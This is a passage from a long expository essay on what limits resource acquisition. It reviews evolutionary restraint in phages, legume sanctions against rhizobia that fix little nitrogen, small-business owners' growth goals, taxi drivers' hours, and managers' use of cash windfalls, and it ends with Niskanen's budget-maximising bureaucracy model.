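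They also compared how much food small sea animals need with how much their habitat provides. If these animals were restrained, the two amounts should be similar. The average food density is often below the estimated minimum the animals need, perhaps because food is patchy and they find the richer spots. Water fleas in fresh water, where food is more plentiful, filter about a tenth as much water for their size as comparable sea animals. This difference fits the theory well, but it does not show that selection against overexploitation caused it.

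### What keeps restraint and what removes it

Some restraint can evolve without patches. A parasite that spreads faster may also cause its host to recover sooner. Lion and Boots (2010), in *Are parasites "prudent" in space?*, note that selection in a well-mixed population then favors the highest ratio of transmission to recovery. A parasite with a transmission rate of 2 and a recovery rate of 0.5 (a ratio of 4) outcompetes one with rates of 3 and 1 (a ratio of 3). This restraint benefits the parasite itself, so the objection about greedy mutants does not apply.

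Restraint that preserves a shared supply also requires consumers to compete mostly with their own relatives, and greedy types to spread between patches more slowly than they ruin them. The damage must fall mainly on those who caused it, unless a partner penalizes them by cutting off the supplies it provides. Greedy consumers that can move on before their patch fails escape the harm and leave it to others.

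A large supply of fresh hosts has a similar effect. According to *Evolution of virulence in emerging epidemics* (2024), selection favors faster transmission at the start of an epidemic, when uninfected hosts are plentiful, which can also increase harm to hosts. In Berngruber and colleagues' model, the deadlier phage increased at first under every level of mixing, then declined as hosts ran out. Differences between places can also weaken restraint. Sato et al. (2024), in *Metapopulation heterogeneities in host mobility, productivity, and immunocompetency*, calculate that pathogens evolve to be more harmful in linked populations with different local conditions than in uniform ones.

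Whether evolved restraint counts as an internal limit depends on the timescale. A prudent T4 phage carries its restraint in its genes and does not become rapacious just because more bacteria are within reach, so its own limit is internal. Over generations the limit is external, because the layout of the cultures kept mutants that take more from spreading, and under free migration any such mutant will spread.

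## Experiments on partners that cut off poor contributors

In the phage experiments, restraint lasted because greedy mutants ruined their own surroundings before they could spread. Restraint can also last when another organism provides the resource and gives less to those that return little. Legumes such as peas, beans and clover do this to bacteria in their roots. This usually works against bacteria that contribute nothing, but it is less reliable against those that contribute somewhat less than others.

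### What the plant and the bacteria supply

Plants need nitrogen but can't use the nitrogen gas in the air. Soil bacteria called rhizobia can "fix" this gas, or turn it into ammonia. When rhizobia enter a legume's root, the root grows a small swelling, or nodule, around them. The plant feeds them carbon compounds from photosynthesis, and they supply ammonia in return. Biologists call a relationship that benefits both sides a mutualism. The bacteria benefit because one cell can have millions of descendants in a nodule within weeks, and some of these return to the soil when the nodule dies.

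Fixing nitrogen takes a lot of energy, which rhizobia could use for their own growth. Suppose a plant has ten nodules, each with a different strain, and supplies each with 100 units of carbon. Every strain spends 30 units on fixing nitrogen and keeps 70. If one strain stops fixing, the plant might grow a little less and supply only 90 units per nodule. The strain that stopped now keeps all 90, while the others keep 60. Strains that fix nothing would therefore spread, even though all the bacteria would be worse off if none fixed nitrogen. Seeds don't carry rhizobia, so a strain that harms one plant can still infect others the next season.

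The plant can remove the advantage with a sanction, cutting the supply to the non-fixing nodule below 60 units. It could instead keep poor strains out before a nodule forms, which biologists call partner choice.

### Soybeans whose bacteria could not contribute

In 2003, Toby Kiers and colleagues tested for sanctions by preventing normally helpful bacteria from fixing nitrogen. They replaced the air around soybean roots with argon and oxygen containing only a trace of nitrogen. They estimated that this reduced fixation to about 1% of normal. The control nodules contained the same strain but were exposed to nitrogen and oxygen in normal proportions, so genetic differences between the bacteria could not explain the results.

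The researchers prevented nitrogen fixation in whole root systems, in one half of a plant's roots, and in single nodules for ten days. In all three experiments, the bacteria that could fix nitrogen reached larger numbers. Preventing fixation cut the bacteria's reproductive success by about half. About twice as many bacteria escaped into the surrounding sand or water when they had been able to fix nitrogen, and they also survived better during five months in sand.

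The plants seem to have controlled the bacteria mainly by limiting their oxygen. Within 48 hours, the non-fixing nodules let in less oxygen and had less of it inside. If the plants had mainly cut the bacteria's carbon supply, the bacteria would have used less oxygen and the level in the nodules would have risen. The bacteria could also have been short of nitrogen, but Kiers and colleagues calculated that even 1% of normal fixation would have supplied enough for them to quadruple in ten days.

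The argon treatment stops bacteria from supplying nitrogen but does not save them the energy they would use to fix it. Oono, Muller and colleagues (2020), in *How do less‐expensive nitrogen alternatives affect legume sanctions on rhizobia?*, point out that the enzyme that fixes nitrogen keeps using energy when there is no nitrogen, and makes hydrogen instead. The soybean experiment therefore measured the penalty for not supplying nitrogen, but could not show whether the energy a real non-fixing strain saves would make up for it. A strain whose numbers are halved by the penalty would have to double its growth by not fixing nitrogen to break even.

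### Whether plants can choose partners in advance

Westhoek, Field and colleagues (2017), in *Policing the legume-Rhizobium symbiosis*, looked for partner choice in peas. They disabled a gene that rhizobia need to fix nitrogen, which gave them two strains that differed only in whether they could fix it. They mixed the strains in ratios of 1:10, 1:1 and 10:1, and stained the nodules three weeks later to see which strain each one held.

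The fixing strain's share of the nodules matched its share of the mixture almost exactly. The slope of the line relating the two was 0.99, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.95 to 1.02. If peas could recognize the better strain, it would have occupied more than its share of the nodules. A difference between the strains appeared after the nodules had formed. Nodules with the fixing strain had an average area of 1.20 mm², compared with 0.52 mm² for those without it.

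This is to be expected, because rhizobia start fixing nitrogen only after they are inside a nodule. Many different mutations can stop a strain from fixing nitrogen, and bacteria evolve much faster than plants. A plant that recognized one kind of poor strain would soon meet another, whereas a sanction based on delivered nitrogen works against all of them. Westhoek and colleagues find the same pattern in other partnerships between species. Fish that visit cleaner fish to have parasites removed can avoid cleaners that have bitten them before. Yucca plants can't tell in advance how many eggs a moth will lay in a flower, so they shed flowers with too many eggs.

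Quides, Stomackin and colleagues reached a different conclusion with another legume in *Lotus japonicus alters in planta fitness of Mesorhizobium loti* (2017). When they gave the plants equal amounts of a good strain and a mediocre one, the good strain was present in 13 of 16 nodules after four weeks and in all 10 sampled after seven. They suggest that the plant aborts some nodules early, which would make this an early sanction rather than a choice in advance. The samples were small, and some nodules held both strains, which makes the good strain's share look larger. The pea experiment is stronger evidence because it averaged 183 nodules per plant.

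### How finely plants discriminate

A strain that fixes no nitrogen is the easiest kind to detect, but one that fixes slightly less than the others and uses the saved resources to grow could be a greater threat to the mutualism. Kiers (2006) adjusted the gas around soybean nodules so that the bacteria fixed about 1%, 17%, 33%, 50% or 100% of their potential, and found that their reproductive success rose with the amount they fixed. However, these bacteria saved no resources by fixing less, so the experiment did not test a strain that benefits from such savings.

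Oono and colleagues compared two strains of a rhizobium that lives on common beans. The ordinary strain stores part of its carbon as PHB, a fat-like substance that helps it survive and reproduce later. A mutant that cannot make PHB fixes more nitrogen for the carbon it uses, so the ordinary strain is the mediocre partner. The researchers divided each plant's roots between two compartments, with one strain in each, and weighed the nodules after seven weeks.

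On plants without nitrogen fertilizer, nodules averaged 3.1 mg with the mediocre strain and 4.3 mg with the better strain, but the evidence for a difference was weak (p = 0.08). Even if the difference is real, the mediocre strain could leave as many descendants as the better one if its stored PHB gave each cell 39% more, assuming the number of bacteria is proportional to nodule weight. Oono and colleagues did not measure PHB's effect on the number of descendants, and they consider it unclear which strain would leave more.

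Peas seem to discriminate more finely. Underwood and Poole (2026), in *Resource allocation to pea plant nodules impacted by nitrogen fixation potential*, compared three closely matched strains, two of which fixed about 67% and 43% as much nitrogen as the best one. They gave plants either one strain or equal amounts of two, and measured the largest nodules after 28 days. The table shows how sharing a plant with another strain changed the size of a strain's nodules.

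| Strain | Sharing with the 100% strain | Sharing with the 67% strain | Sharing with the 43% strain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | – | No clear change | No clear change |
| 67% | Smaller | – | No clear change |
| 43% | Smaller | Smaller | – |

The 67% strain did badly only when the plant also had a better strain, so peas do not apply a fixed minimum. They also compare nodules across the whole root system. When Underwood and Poole split the roots between two pots and put a different strain in each, the poorer strain's nodules were as stunted as when both strains were in both pots.

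A relative standard can let poor partners benefit when good ones are scarce. In another experiment, Underwood and Poole varied the proportions of the best strain and the 43% strain from 1:9 to 9:1. The more nodules the poorer strain occupied, the larger its nodules grew, until they were nearly as large as those of the best strain. Their explanation is that a plant with few good nodules cannot meet its needs from them alone. A shortage of good nodules could also explain the weak result in beans, where the better strain formed nodules slowly and the plants remained short of nitrogen.

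### Inside a sanctioned nodule

In *Inhibition of rhizobial cheaters by the host Medicago truncatula*, Chen, Raisin and colleagues (2025) examined what happens in a nodule when the plant sanctions it. They studied barrel medick, a small relative of alfalfa. They stopped fixation in some plants by using mutant bacteria and in others by replacing the nitrogen in the air with argon. They gave a third group so much nitrogen fertilizer that the plants had little need for the bacteria. Then they compared the proteins and other chemicals in these plants' nodules with those in normal nodules.

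The plants withdrew support from the bacteria. The nodules were paler because they contained less leghemoglobin, a protein that carries oxygen to the bacteria. They also had less of a group of small plant proteins that help turn rhizobia into nitrogen-fixing cells. They produced more of the defensive proteins that plants use against infections and normally suppress in a healthy nodule. The bacteria showed signs of stress, and their proteins became more like those of rhizobia living free in the soil.

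These measurements record changes that occur together, so they can't show which changes harm the bacteria and which merely accompany a nodule's decline. They do suggest that a sanction involves more than a reduced supply of carbon or oxygen.

Pál, Lima and colleagues (2025), in *Diverse triggers, common outcome*, studied five barrel medick mutants whose nodules fail to fix nitrogen because of different defects in the plant's genes. The nodules of all five aged prematurely. The plant seems to respond to a nodule's failure whatever the cause, even when the bacteria are not at fault.

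The penalty can also come late. In pea nodules, the bacteria that fix nitrogen, called bacteroids, can no longer reproduce, but other bacteria in the same nodule can. Underwood, Jorrin and colleagues (2026), in *Pea plants conditionally sanction less effectively fixing rhizobia*, counted both kinds after 28 days. A strain that was intermediate at fixing nitrogen had fewer bacteroids and smaller reproductive cells when it shared the plant with a better strain than when it shared with a non-fixing one, but it had no fewer reproductive cells. Nodules with the non-fixing strain contained more reproductive cells than nodules with the best strain.

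In an earlier experiment from the same laboratory, the number of viable bacteria in sanctioned nodules had fallen sharply by day 56. The sanction therefore reduces the number of a strain's descendants only if most of the bacteria are still in the nodule by then. This may also explain why a non-fixing mutant had lost no fitness after five weeks in a soybean study cited by Westhoek and colleagues.

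### Sharing a nodule with a better strain

A poor strain might avoid a sanction by living in the same nodule as a good one. Underwood and colleagues examined 21 pea nodules that held both a fixing and a non-fixing strain. The plant treated each nodule as a whole, like one with an intermediate strain, so both strains suffered. Underwood and colleagues conclude that sharing a nodule offers a poor strain no obvious escape. However, the non-fixing strain still had more reproductive cells than the fixing strain in these nodules.

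Other experiments have given mixed results on whether plants can target one strain within a nodule. Quides and colleagues found more of the helpful strain than expected in 15 of 19 shared *Lotus* nodules. *Managing Friends and Foes* also reports such sanctions in peas, but finds that they trade off with the plant's defense against attackers. In alfalfa, *Mixed Nodule Infection in Sinorhizobium meliloti–Medicago sativa Symbiosis* reports that an unhelpful strain thrived in some shared nodules and seemed to face little or no sanction.

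How much this matters depends on how common shared nodules are. They made up about 2% of the nodules in Westhoek and colleagues' pea experiments, but between 27% and 100% in the alfalfa experiments. In the peas, shared nodules were more common when the bacteria were denser.

Bacteria can also interfere directly with the plant's control. According to *Explaining the persistence of less-mutualistic rhizobia despite legume host sanctions*, a conference abstract, rhizobia that disrupt signaling by the plant hormone ethylene accumulate more resources in their nodules. These rhizobia could receive more from the plant without supplying more nitrogen.

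### Plants with another source of nitrogen

Fertilizer reduces the plant's need for rhizobia, but experiments have produced conflicting results on how this affects sanctions. In Kiers's 2006 soybean experiment, added nitrate made sanctions more severe. Regus, Gano and colleagues (2014), in *Efficiency of partner choice and sanctions in Lotus*, reported that fertilizer made no difference. Fronk, Ortiz-Barbosa and colleagues (2025), in *Nitrogen fertilization nullifies host sanctions against non-fixing rhizobia*, found that it eliminated sanctions against rhizobia that don't fix nitrogen.

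Fronk and colleagues grew 280 *Lotus japonicus* plants with a nitrogen-fixing strain of bacteria, a non-fixing strain, both or neither. Some plants received no added nitrogen, and the rest received one of four nitrogen fertilizers. The unfertilized plants favored the fixing strain. The fertilized plants did not discriminate, but they formed only miniature nodules with few bacteria of either kind, so neither strain benefited much.

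Similarly, in Oono and colleagues' beans, average nodule weights at the highest dose of nitrate fell to 1.6 mg for the mediocre strain and 1.9 mg for the better one, and the difference was no longer detectable. The mediocre strain also stored only about half as much PHB per cell, so it lost part of what it gained by fixing less nitrogen.

The conflicting results may come from differences between the plants. Regus and colleagues worked with a wild species that botanists have since moved out of the genus *Lotus*. The experiments also made different comparisons, and a plant may still distinguish a non-fixing strain from a good one when it can no longer distinguish a mediocre strain from a good one. Field evidence is also mixed. Oono and colleagues cite one study in which years of added nitrogen may have made beneficial rhizobia less common, and another in which crop management had little effect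 on them.

### Poor strains in the field and plants that lost the symbiosis

Sanctions have not eliminated poor strains. In farm fields, rhizobia that fix little or no nitrogen can outcompete beneficial ones, according to LMU's *Ineffective root nodule symbiosis*. When farmers add a superior strain to the soil, the local bacteria often still occupy most of the nodules. Underwood and Poole's experiment suggests that the new strain may then fail to spread because a plant with mostly poor nodules largely stops sanctioning them.

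Plants can nevertheless quickly shift the balance toward beneficial strains. In an experiment by Batstone and colleagues, described in The Molecular Ecologist's *Hosts select symbionts for greater mutual benefit, an evolutionary experiment shows* (2020), the more beneficial of the starting strains rapidly became more common on all five lines of barrel medick, including the less selective ones. But hosts differ in this ability. Of the two hosts compared in *genetic variation in host selectivity* (2026), the one with larger and more variable nodules was less effective at favoring beneficial strains.

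The ability to form nodules is scattered among related plant families, and some legumes lack it. Many biologists think this is because the ability was lost repeatedly. Underwood and Poole suggest that poor strains may have caused some of these losses by taking over so many nodules that the plant no longer benefited. Their experiment supports the first step of this explanation, because a poor strain escaped most of the penalty when it dominated, but it doesn't connect this to the loss of nodules in any particular lineage. A lineage growing in nitrogen-rich soil could also lose its nodules because it didn't need them.

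### What the bacteria would do without sanctions

This kind of restraint requires a host that can detect how much each partner delivers, controls something the partner needs, and has enough good partners to do without the poor ones. The penalty must exceed what a partner gains by contributing less, and it must arrive before the partner's descendants leave. When any of these conditions fails, a strain that contributes less can spread. The dominant poor strain in peas is an example, and the bean strain with its stored PHB may be another.

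As with the prudent phages, the bacteria's restraint is genetic, but over many generations it depends on an external limit, the plants' sanctions. If sanctions stopped, today's rhizobia would presumably keep fixing nitrogen for a while, but mutants that kept more of the carbon for themselves could spread.

None of these experiments shows how far that would go. Fertilized *Lotus* plants stop discriminating, but they also shrink their nodules, so the bacteria's supply stays limited. A better test would be to grow rhizobia for many generations on plants that feed every nodule equally well. Underwood and Poole propose screening a collection of mutant peas for plants with defective sanctions, to find the genes involved. Such plants could also make that test possible.

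## Surveys and financial data on firms that stop growing

Unlike bacteria, people who are starting a business can be asked whether they would take more if nothing penalized them for it. In the United States, about three-quarters of them say they want to stay small, and few of their firms grow much. Managers who run companies for outside shareholders behave less consistently. Some who received a windfall and had no good use for it bought other companies, while others expanded less once the law protected them from takeover.

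### Firms that cannot grow and owners who do not want to

In 1937 the economist Ronald Coase asked why firms do some work themselves and buy the rest on the market. A firm that employs a bookkeeper doesn't have to find and bargain with an outside one, but it has one more person to supervise, and coordination gets harder as the staff grows. In Coase's account, a firm stops expanding when organizing one more task internally costs as much as buying it from someone else.

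Suppose each worker in a plumbing firm brings in $100,000 a year and earns $70,000, and coordinating n workers costs $2,500 × n² a year. Profit is highest with six workers, at $90,000. Now suppose the owner dislikes supervising people and would give up $20,000 a year in profit for each worker they didn't have to supervise. This owner does best with two workers and a profit of $50,000. Coordination costs are an external limit on both firms, but the second firm is smaller because of an internal one, the owner's dislike of supervising.

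If a government paid $20,000 a year toward each worker's wage, the first owner would expand to ten workers and the second to six. So an owner who really prefers a small firm may still hire if the subsidy is large enough.

External limits unrelated to coordination can also stop a firm from growing. Rivals may cut their prices until new customers bring in little profit, or a bank may refuse a loan for a second van. Hurst and Pugsley (2011) note in *What Do Small Businesses Do?* that economists have usually explained differences in growth by luck, the owner's ability and access to credit. Those explanations assume that every owner wants a bigger firm.

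### What new owners said they wanted

Hurst and Pugsley checked this assumption with data from the Panel Study of Entrepreneurial Dynamics. Its staff screened 31,845 people in 2005 and found 1,214 who were setting up a business that had not yet begun to operate. These people had not yet tried to grow their businesses, so they had no failure to explain away.

Interviewers asked respondents whether they wanted their business to be as large as possible or "a size I can manage myself or with a few key employees". Only 24% wanted it as large as possible. The median respondent expected to have four employees after five years, and three-quarters expected ten or fewer.

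Respondents also gave up to two reasons for starting the business, in their own words. About 51% gave a nonfinancial reason, such as being their own boss, setting their own hours or enjoying the work. A business idea or new product was mentioned by 41%, though Hurst and Pugsley also counted people who cited experience in the field in this group. Only 34% mentioned income, and 4% said they lacked other job options.

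These motives were only weakly related to the size people wanted. Among those who named neither a nonfinancial reason nor a business idea, most of whom wanted income, 29% hoped for the largest possible firm and about seven in ten preferred a small one. Hurst and Pugsley's estimates imply that about 24% of people with only nonfinancial reasons hoped for the largest possible firm, as did about 32% of those with only a business idea.

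Few of the businesses grew. Four years later, 162 respondents had revenue from the same venture, and nearly all their firms had at most one employee. A larger survey by the Kauffman Foundation, which studies entrepreneurship, followed firms founded in 2004. Of the 2,617 that survived to 2008, 42% had added staff, but only 11% had added more than five people and 4% more than ten. Age makes little difference to size, as 86% of American firms between 10 and 25 years old had fewer than 20 employees in 2005.

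Part of the reason may be that some trades suit small firms. A plumber or dentist needs little equipment that a larger staff could share. Hurst and Pugsley found that 40 of 294 industries contained two-thirds of all firms with fewer than 20 employees, mostly in trades such as building, law, medicine and restaurants. In a comment printed with the paper, the economist John Haltiwanger replied that even a detailed industry classification explains only 12% of the variation in whether a firm is that small. Accounting has many tiny firms, but the average accounting employee works for a company with more than 15,000 people, so the trade itself evidently does not prevent growth.

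Haltiwanger also pointed out that the typical firm's growth is a poor guide to the growth of all firms combined. New firms and those growing by more than 20% a year account for nearly 80% of the jobs that American firms create. A few firms can therefore produce a lot of total growth even if most firms stop growing early.

### Whether owners were only predicting their limits

Some people may say they want a small firm because they doubt that a bank would lend to them or that they could run a company of 50 people. The survey's wording makes this hard to rule out, since "a size I can manage" refers to ability as well as desire.

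Comments on Hurst and Pugsley's paper by Antoinette Schoar, an economist at MIT, support this objection. She had worked with Dean Karlan and others on management training for small business owners in developing countries, and reported that the training could change how large the owners wanted their firms to be. At least some of them had lacked interest in growth because of limits they thought they faced. This evidence may not fully apply to the United States, where far fewer people start a business because they can't find a job, but American owners could also lower their ambitions to fit what seems possible.

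Another economist, Edward Lazear, doubted that people report their motives accurately. He regularly asked his business students whether they were taking the degree for the money, and only a handful ever said yes. He suggested asking owners how much income they would give up to be their own boss.

Small business owners' earnings give a rough indication of how much they value independence. *Wealth, Tastes, and Entrepreneurial Choice* (Hurst and Pugsley, 2015) cites research showing that the median owner earns less than they would have earned as an employee. If owners accept this willingly, independence must be worth something to them. But self-employed people underreport their income to household surveys by about 25%, which accounts for some of the gap, and Lazear's data showed the self-employed earning more once he allowed for differences between individuals. Researchers still disagree about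 how much income owners give up, and whether they give up any.

People who come into money depend less on credit, but if they then start businesses, it doesn't follow that lack of credit had been holding them back. In Hurst and Pugsley's 2015 model, everyone has the same ability and nobody needs capital to start a firm. People differ only in their wealth and in how much they value running their own business, yet richer people are still more likely to own one.

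Richer people can better afford to give up income to own a business. Suppose satisfaction from spending rises with its logarithm, and owning a business means giving up $10,000 a year. The loss is ln(50/40) = 0.22 for someone who would otherwise spend $50,000, but only ln(200/190) = 0.05 for someone who would otherwise spend $200,000. If independence is worth 0.1 to both, only the richer person starts a business. An inheritance could therefore lead someone to open a small firm they don't want to expand. Growth in existing firms after an inheritance would be better evidence of a credit limit.

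Many owners probably do prefer a small firm, since they said so before they had tried to grow and named modest numbers when asked separately about staff. The figure of three-quarters is less certain because it includes an unknown number of people who would want more if they thought they could get it.

### Taxi drivers and daily income targets

Taxi drivers decide every day when they have earned enough. A typical New York driver leases a cab for 12 hours, pays a fixed fee plus fuel, and keeps all the fares. No employer sets the driver's hours, so an outside limit seldom explains why a driver goes home early.

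Camerer, Babcock and colleagues found in *Labor Supply of New York City Cab Drivers* (1997) that drivers worked fewer hours on days when they earned more per hour. They concluded that drivers aim for a certain income each day and stop when they reach it. A driver with a target of $240 works ten hours at $24 an hour but only eight at $30. If drivers followed their targets exactly, the elasticity of hours would be −1, so a 1% rise in hourly earnings would reduce hours by 1%. They would then have a goal that can be fully met each day and resets the next.

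Quitting at a daily income target is an inefficient way to earn a living, because the driver works longest on the worst days. The economist Henry Farber has for years disputed the finding that drivers do this. In *Is Tomorrow Another Day?*, an early study of when drivers end their shifts, Farber argues that one good day barely changes a person's wealth, so the hours already worked should affect the decision to stop much more than the money already earned.

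The early studies relied on small collections of handwritten trip sheets. For *Why You Can't Find a Taxi in the Rain* (2014), Farber obtained electronic records of every New York taxi trip from 2009 to 2013 and analyzed a random sample of 8,802 drivers and 5,047,343 shifts. Drivers tended to work longer when hourly earnings were higher, whether or not they could have expected the higher earnings. Individual drivers differed widely, but few worked much less when earnings rose.

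The title of Farber's paper refers to a popular application of the target theory. Rain supposedly raises demand, so drivers reach their earnings targets early and stop work. Farber found 7.1% fewer taxis on the streets in rainy hours, but hourly earnings were the same as in dry ones. Cabs had passengers for 4.8% more of the time, but slow traffic cut the distance they covered with passengers by 2.4%. Since drivers earned no more per hour in the rain, they could not have been reaching their targets sooner. Farber suggests that they stop because driving in the rain is unpleasant.

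A more careful version of the theory sets the target at what the driver expects to earn that day. The driver values each dollar below the target more than each dollar above it (1 + α versus 1 − α in Farber's equations). With α = 0.1 and a moderate dislike of long hours (ν = 1), the driver stops exactly at the target only if hourly earnings are within about 5% of what the driver expected. Outside that range, higher pay leads to longer hours. Only about an eighth of the variation in hourly earnings was unexpected, so targets can explain little about drivers' hours.

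Farber's data make it implausible that taxi drivers in general work toward a fixed income target, but targets may still influence workers in other jobs. In a field experiment that Farber cites, bicycle messengers worked more overall but fewer hours per day in months when they were paid a higher rate.

Drivers without an income target also stop. Shifts averaged about nine hours, although a lease allows 12, presumably because each further hour is more tiring and leaves less time for everything else. A lasting raise has a different effect from a good day because it makes the driver richer for years. Farber cites an estimate, based on two fare increases, that drivers cut their hours by about 2% for each permanent 10% rise in pay. Their income still rose by nearly 8%, and they took the rest of the gain as free time.

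### Companies that won a lawsuit

Owners and taxi drivers who take on more work bear the burden themselves, but managers of a company with outside shareholders can expand with other people's money. A well-run company with no good investments to make would pay its spare cash to the shareholders, who could use it elsewhere.

Blanchard, Lopez-de-Silanes and Shleifer (1994), in *What do firms do with cash windfalls?*, looked for companies that suddenly had more cash but no better uses for it than before. From 110 companies that had won or lost lawsuits, they kept 11 winners. The lawsuits concerned matters such as discontinued products, so winning did not improve the companies' business prospects. Those prospects were generally poor, as the stock market valued the median company at 52 cents per dollar of assets on its books. Most of the awards, after tax and legal fees, exceeded a year's operating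 income.

| Use of the award | Median company, as a share of the award |
|---|---|
| Buying other companies | 101% |
| Buying back shares | 29% |
| Extra pay for the top three executives | 16% |
| Extra investment in the existing business | 6% |
| Increase in dividends | 0% |

The figures cover two to four years. They add up to more than the award because each is a separate median and the companies had other money to spend. Most of the companies also borrowed more than before, although they had just received cash.

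Several companies bought businesses they knew little about. DASA, which had made telephone equipment, acquired oil wells and a credit collection agency, and sold two of its three new businesses within two years. Blanchard and colleagues estimated what each company would have been worth if it had earned 10% a year on the money it put into research, equipment and acquisitions. After three years, the median company was worth $31 million less than this estimate.

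Blanchard and colleagues conclude that the managers wanted their companies to survive as independent firms with themselves in charge. This is the clearest case of overaccumulation among the firms discussed here. The managers also seem to have valued assets partly as protection, as in Omohundro's and Bostrom's argument. However, the sample is only 11 companies, most of them struggling, and each received a single payment. The study shows that a shortage of cash had been restraining these managers, but it can't show whether any amount would have satisfied them.

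### Managers protected from takeover

A company that buys a majority of another company's shares can replace that company's managers. In the 1980s, many American states passed laws that made such takeovers harder. Bertrand and Mullainathan (2003), in *Enjoying the Quiet Life?*, used these laws to study what managers do when shareholders have less control over them. Each state's law covered companies legally registered there, which often had factories in other states. Bertrand and Mullainathan could therefore compare factories in the same place, some owned by companies with the new protection and others by companies without it.

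Bertrand and Mullainathan found that managers protected from takeovers opened fewer new plants, closed fewer old ones, and paid higher wages, especially to white-collar workers, while productivity and profits fell. If managers generally wanted the largest possible company, the protected ones should have built more. Bertrand and Mullainathan suggest that managers may prefer a quiet life to building an empire, since opening a plant is hard work and closing one means conflict with staff.

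This is evidence of the relevant kind of restraint, because expansion slowed even as a major outside limit weakened. The firms were not thrifty, though, since shareholders lost money and managers kept old plants that stricter owners might have closed.

The managers who won lawsuits behaved differently from those protected by the new laws, perhaps because they still had to fear a takeover. Three of the 11 companies made no acquisitions after their awards, and all three merged with another firm within three years. Buying oil wells may have wasted money, but it made a company less attractive to a buyer than holding the cash would have. Managers with legal protection needed such defenses less. If this explanation is right, managers expanded partly to avoid being taken over, and did so less when the threat fell. A manager who valued size for its own sake would have kept expanding. Neither study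 tests this directly, and the companies also differed in other ways. In particular, the new laws gave managers more freedom but no cash.

### What limits the money managers keep

Ordinary companies hold reserves for much the same reason that a starling with unreliable food puts on fat. Opler, Pinkowitz and colleagues (1999) examined public companies in the United States from 1971 to 1994 and found that those with riskier income or strong growth opportunities held more cash relative to their other assets. Large companies and those with high credit ratings held less, because they could raise money easily. This pattern fits a trade-off between the safety that cash provides and the return it could earn elsewhere, although companies that did well tended to hold more than the trade-off predicts.

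Shareholders have several ways to keep managers from retaining too much cash. Dividends and share buybacks take cash out of the company. Debt commits managers to regular payments and lets lenders step in if they miss one. A board of directors can refuse a bad acquisition or dismiss the chief executive.

A takeover is the last resort, and a low share price makes it profitable. If a business worth $50 million also holds $50 million in cash, and investors expect the managers to waste half the cash, the whole company sells for about $75 million. A buyer who pays $85 million gets assets worth $100 million, and the old shareholders are $10 million better off. The threat of a takeover should encourage managers to pay out the cash before a buyer appears. Managers can also deter buyers by spending the cash on something that is hard to sell, as Blanchard and colleagues think many of the companies they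 studied did.

Managers also used company money to weaken the owners' control. Berkey Photo's largest shareholder held 16% of the company and planned to raise its stake to 45%. Berkey bought the shareholder's stake for more than the market price, and the plan ended. UNC Resources paid a large shareholder in a deal under which the shareholder promised not to bid for the company for ten years. An outside limit on a resource is less dependable when that resource can be used to remove the limit.

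The limits worked better where managers were also owners. Howell and Jamesbury paid out 43% and 56% of their awards in extra dividends, far more than the other companies. Managers and their families held large stakes in both, so much of the money went to them. They gained more by taking the money out than by keeping it in the company, so the payouts aren't evidence that they wanted less.

### Whether competition removes firms that do not grow

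In the beetle example, fast eaters replaced slow ones because both ate the same plants. A firm that expands may likewise take customers from one that doesn't. If this happened often, the contented firms in a survey would mostly be young ones that had not yet failed.

The evidence is limited, but in Hurst and Pugsley's survey, owners who gave nonfinancial reasons for starting a firm were at least as likely to be in business four years later as those who started because they had a business idea. An owner who enjoys the work will accept profits so low that someone else would close the firm. Many old plumbing, painting and electrical firms have never grown beyond a few people.

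Haltiwanger objected that unproductive and unprofitable firms do close in large numbers, whatever their owners say in surveys. But these closures select for profit rather than growth. A two-person firm that covers its costs can last for decades, particularly if its customers are local and value personal service. In industries where larger firms have much lower costs, a small firm has to grow or accept a worse position. In American retailing, for example, a small number of companies created almost all the new jobs between 2003 and 2005.

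Farber's taxi data suggest that markets can also select against people who pass up good opportunities. New drivers whose hours rose less when earnings were higher were more likely to quit, and those who stayed adjusted their hours more as they gained experience. Some drivers may have quit for unrelated reasons, but a driver who goes home early on the best days has to work more hours overall for the same income.

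Governments also shelter small firms from competition. In the United States, small firms get subsidized loans and exemptions from rules, some of which they lose if they grow past a certain number of employees. Small firms also pay less tax than they owe. Small businesses and the self-employed accounted for $257 billion of the $345 billion in tax that Americans failed to pay in 2001, according to official estimates quoted in the discussion of Hurst and Pugsley's paper. Some small firms might not survive without this help, and others might expand if growing did not mean losing it. Public agencies do not have to make a profit, so an official who prefers a smaller organization faces different pressures.

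## Budget data and surveys of officials in public agencies

The head of a public agency can't keep the money it saves, and has no shareholders who want it back. In the best-known economic model, such officials seek the largest possible budget and stop only when the legislature won't pay more. The evidence does not support this as a general rule. Some senior officials have tried to give away large parts of their departments, and others have turned down money that came with unwelcome work. But many of them seem to have wanted influence or independence instead, which, like money, are useful for many goals.

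### Why an official might want a larger budget

Niskanen (1968), in *The Peculiar Economics of Bureaucracy*, listed what the head of an agency might care about: salary, perquisites, reputation, power, patronage, and how easy the agency is to manage and to change. He argued that all of these rise with the agency's total budget, so even an official who cares little about money and wants to serve the public would seek a larger budget. His 1971 book, *Bureaucracy and Representative Government*, developed the model. Miller and Moe credit it with giving theoretical support to the view that bureaucracy is a basic cause of excessive government growth.

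*The Dunleavy and Niskanen Models of Bureaucracy* (Dollery and Hamburger, 1995) reports that the book qualified one part of the argument. An agency with a rising budget is easier to run than one with a flat budget, but a large agency is no easier to run than a small one. An official who values increases because they make the agency easier to run has no budget level at which to stop.

In the model, an agency has a single buyer, its sponsor, which is usually a legislature. The agency offers a whole year's output for a whole year's budget instead of charging for each unit of service, and the sponsor can take the offer or leave it. The sponsor knows what the service is worth but not the lowest cost of providing it, and the agency's head has no reason to reveal that cost. The head can look for the largest output the sponsor would still accept, and exaggerate the cost of anything smaller.

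In Niskanen's numerical example, the first unit of service is worth about $200 to the sponsor, and each further unit is worth $1 less than the one before. Q units are worth 200Q − Q²/2 in total and cost at least 75Q + Q²/4 to produce. The last row of the table uses a lower minimum cost, 25Q + Q²/4.

| | Output | Budget | Lowest possible cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Competing suppliers | 100 | $10,000 | $10,000 |
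| Agency | 167 | $19,444 | $19,444 |
| Agency with cheaper production | 200 | $20,000 | $15,000 |

In the second row, the budget stops growing when the service costs as much as it is worth to the sponsor. The agency produces the service without waste, but the sponsor would be equally well off without the service. In the last row, the budget stops growing at 200 units because another unit would be worth nothing to the sponsor, and the agency has $5,000 more than it needs.

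Both limits are external. If the first unit were worth $230 instead of $200, the agency in the second row would grow by 40 units and competing suppliers by 24. Niskanen expected officials to spend a significant part of their time promoting demand for what they produce.

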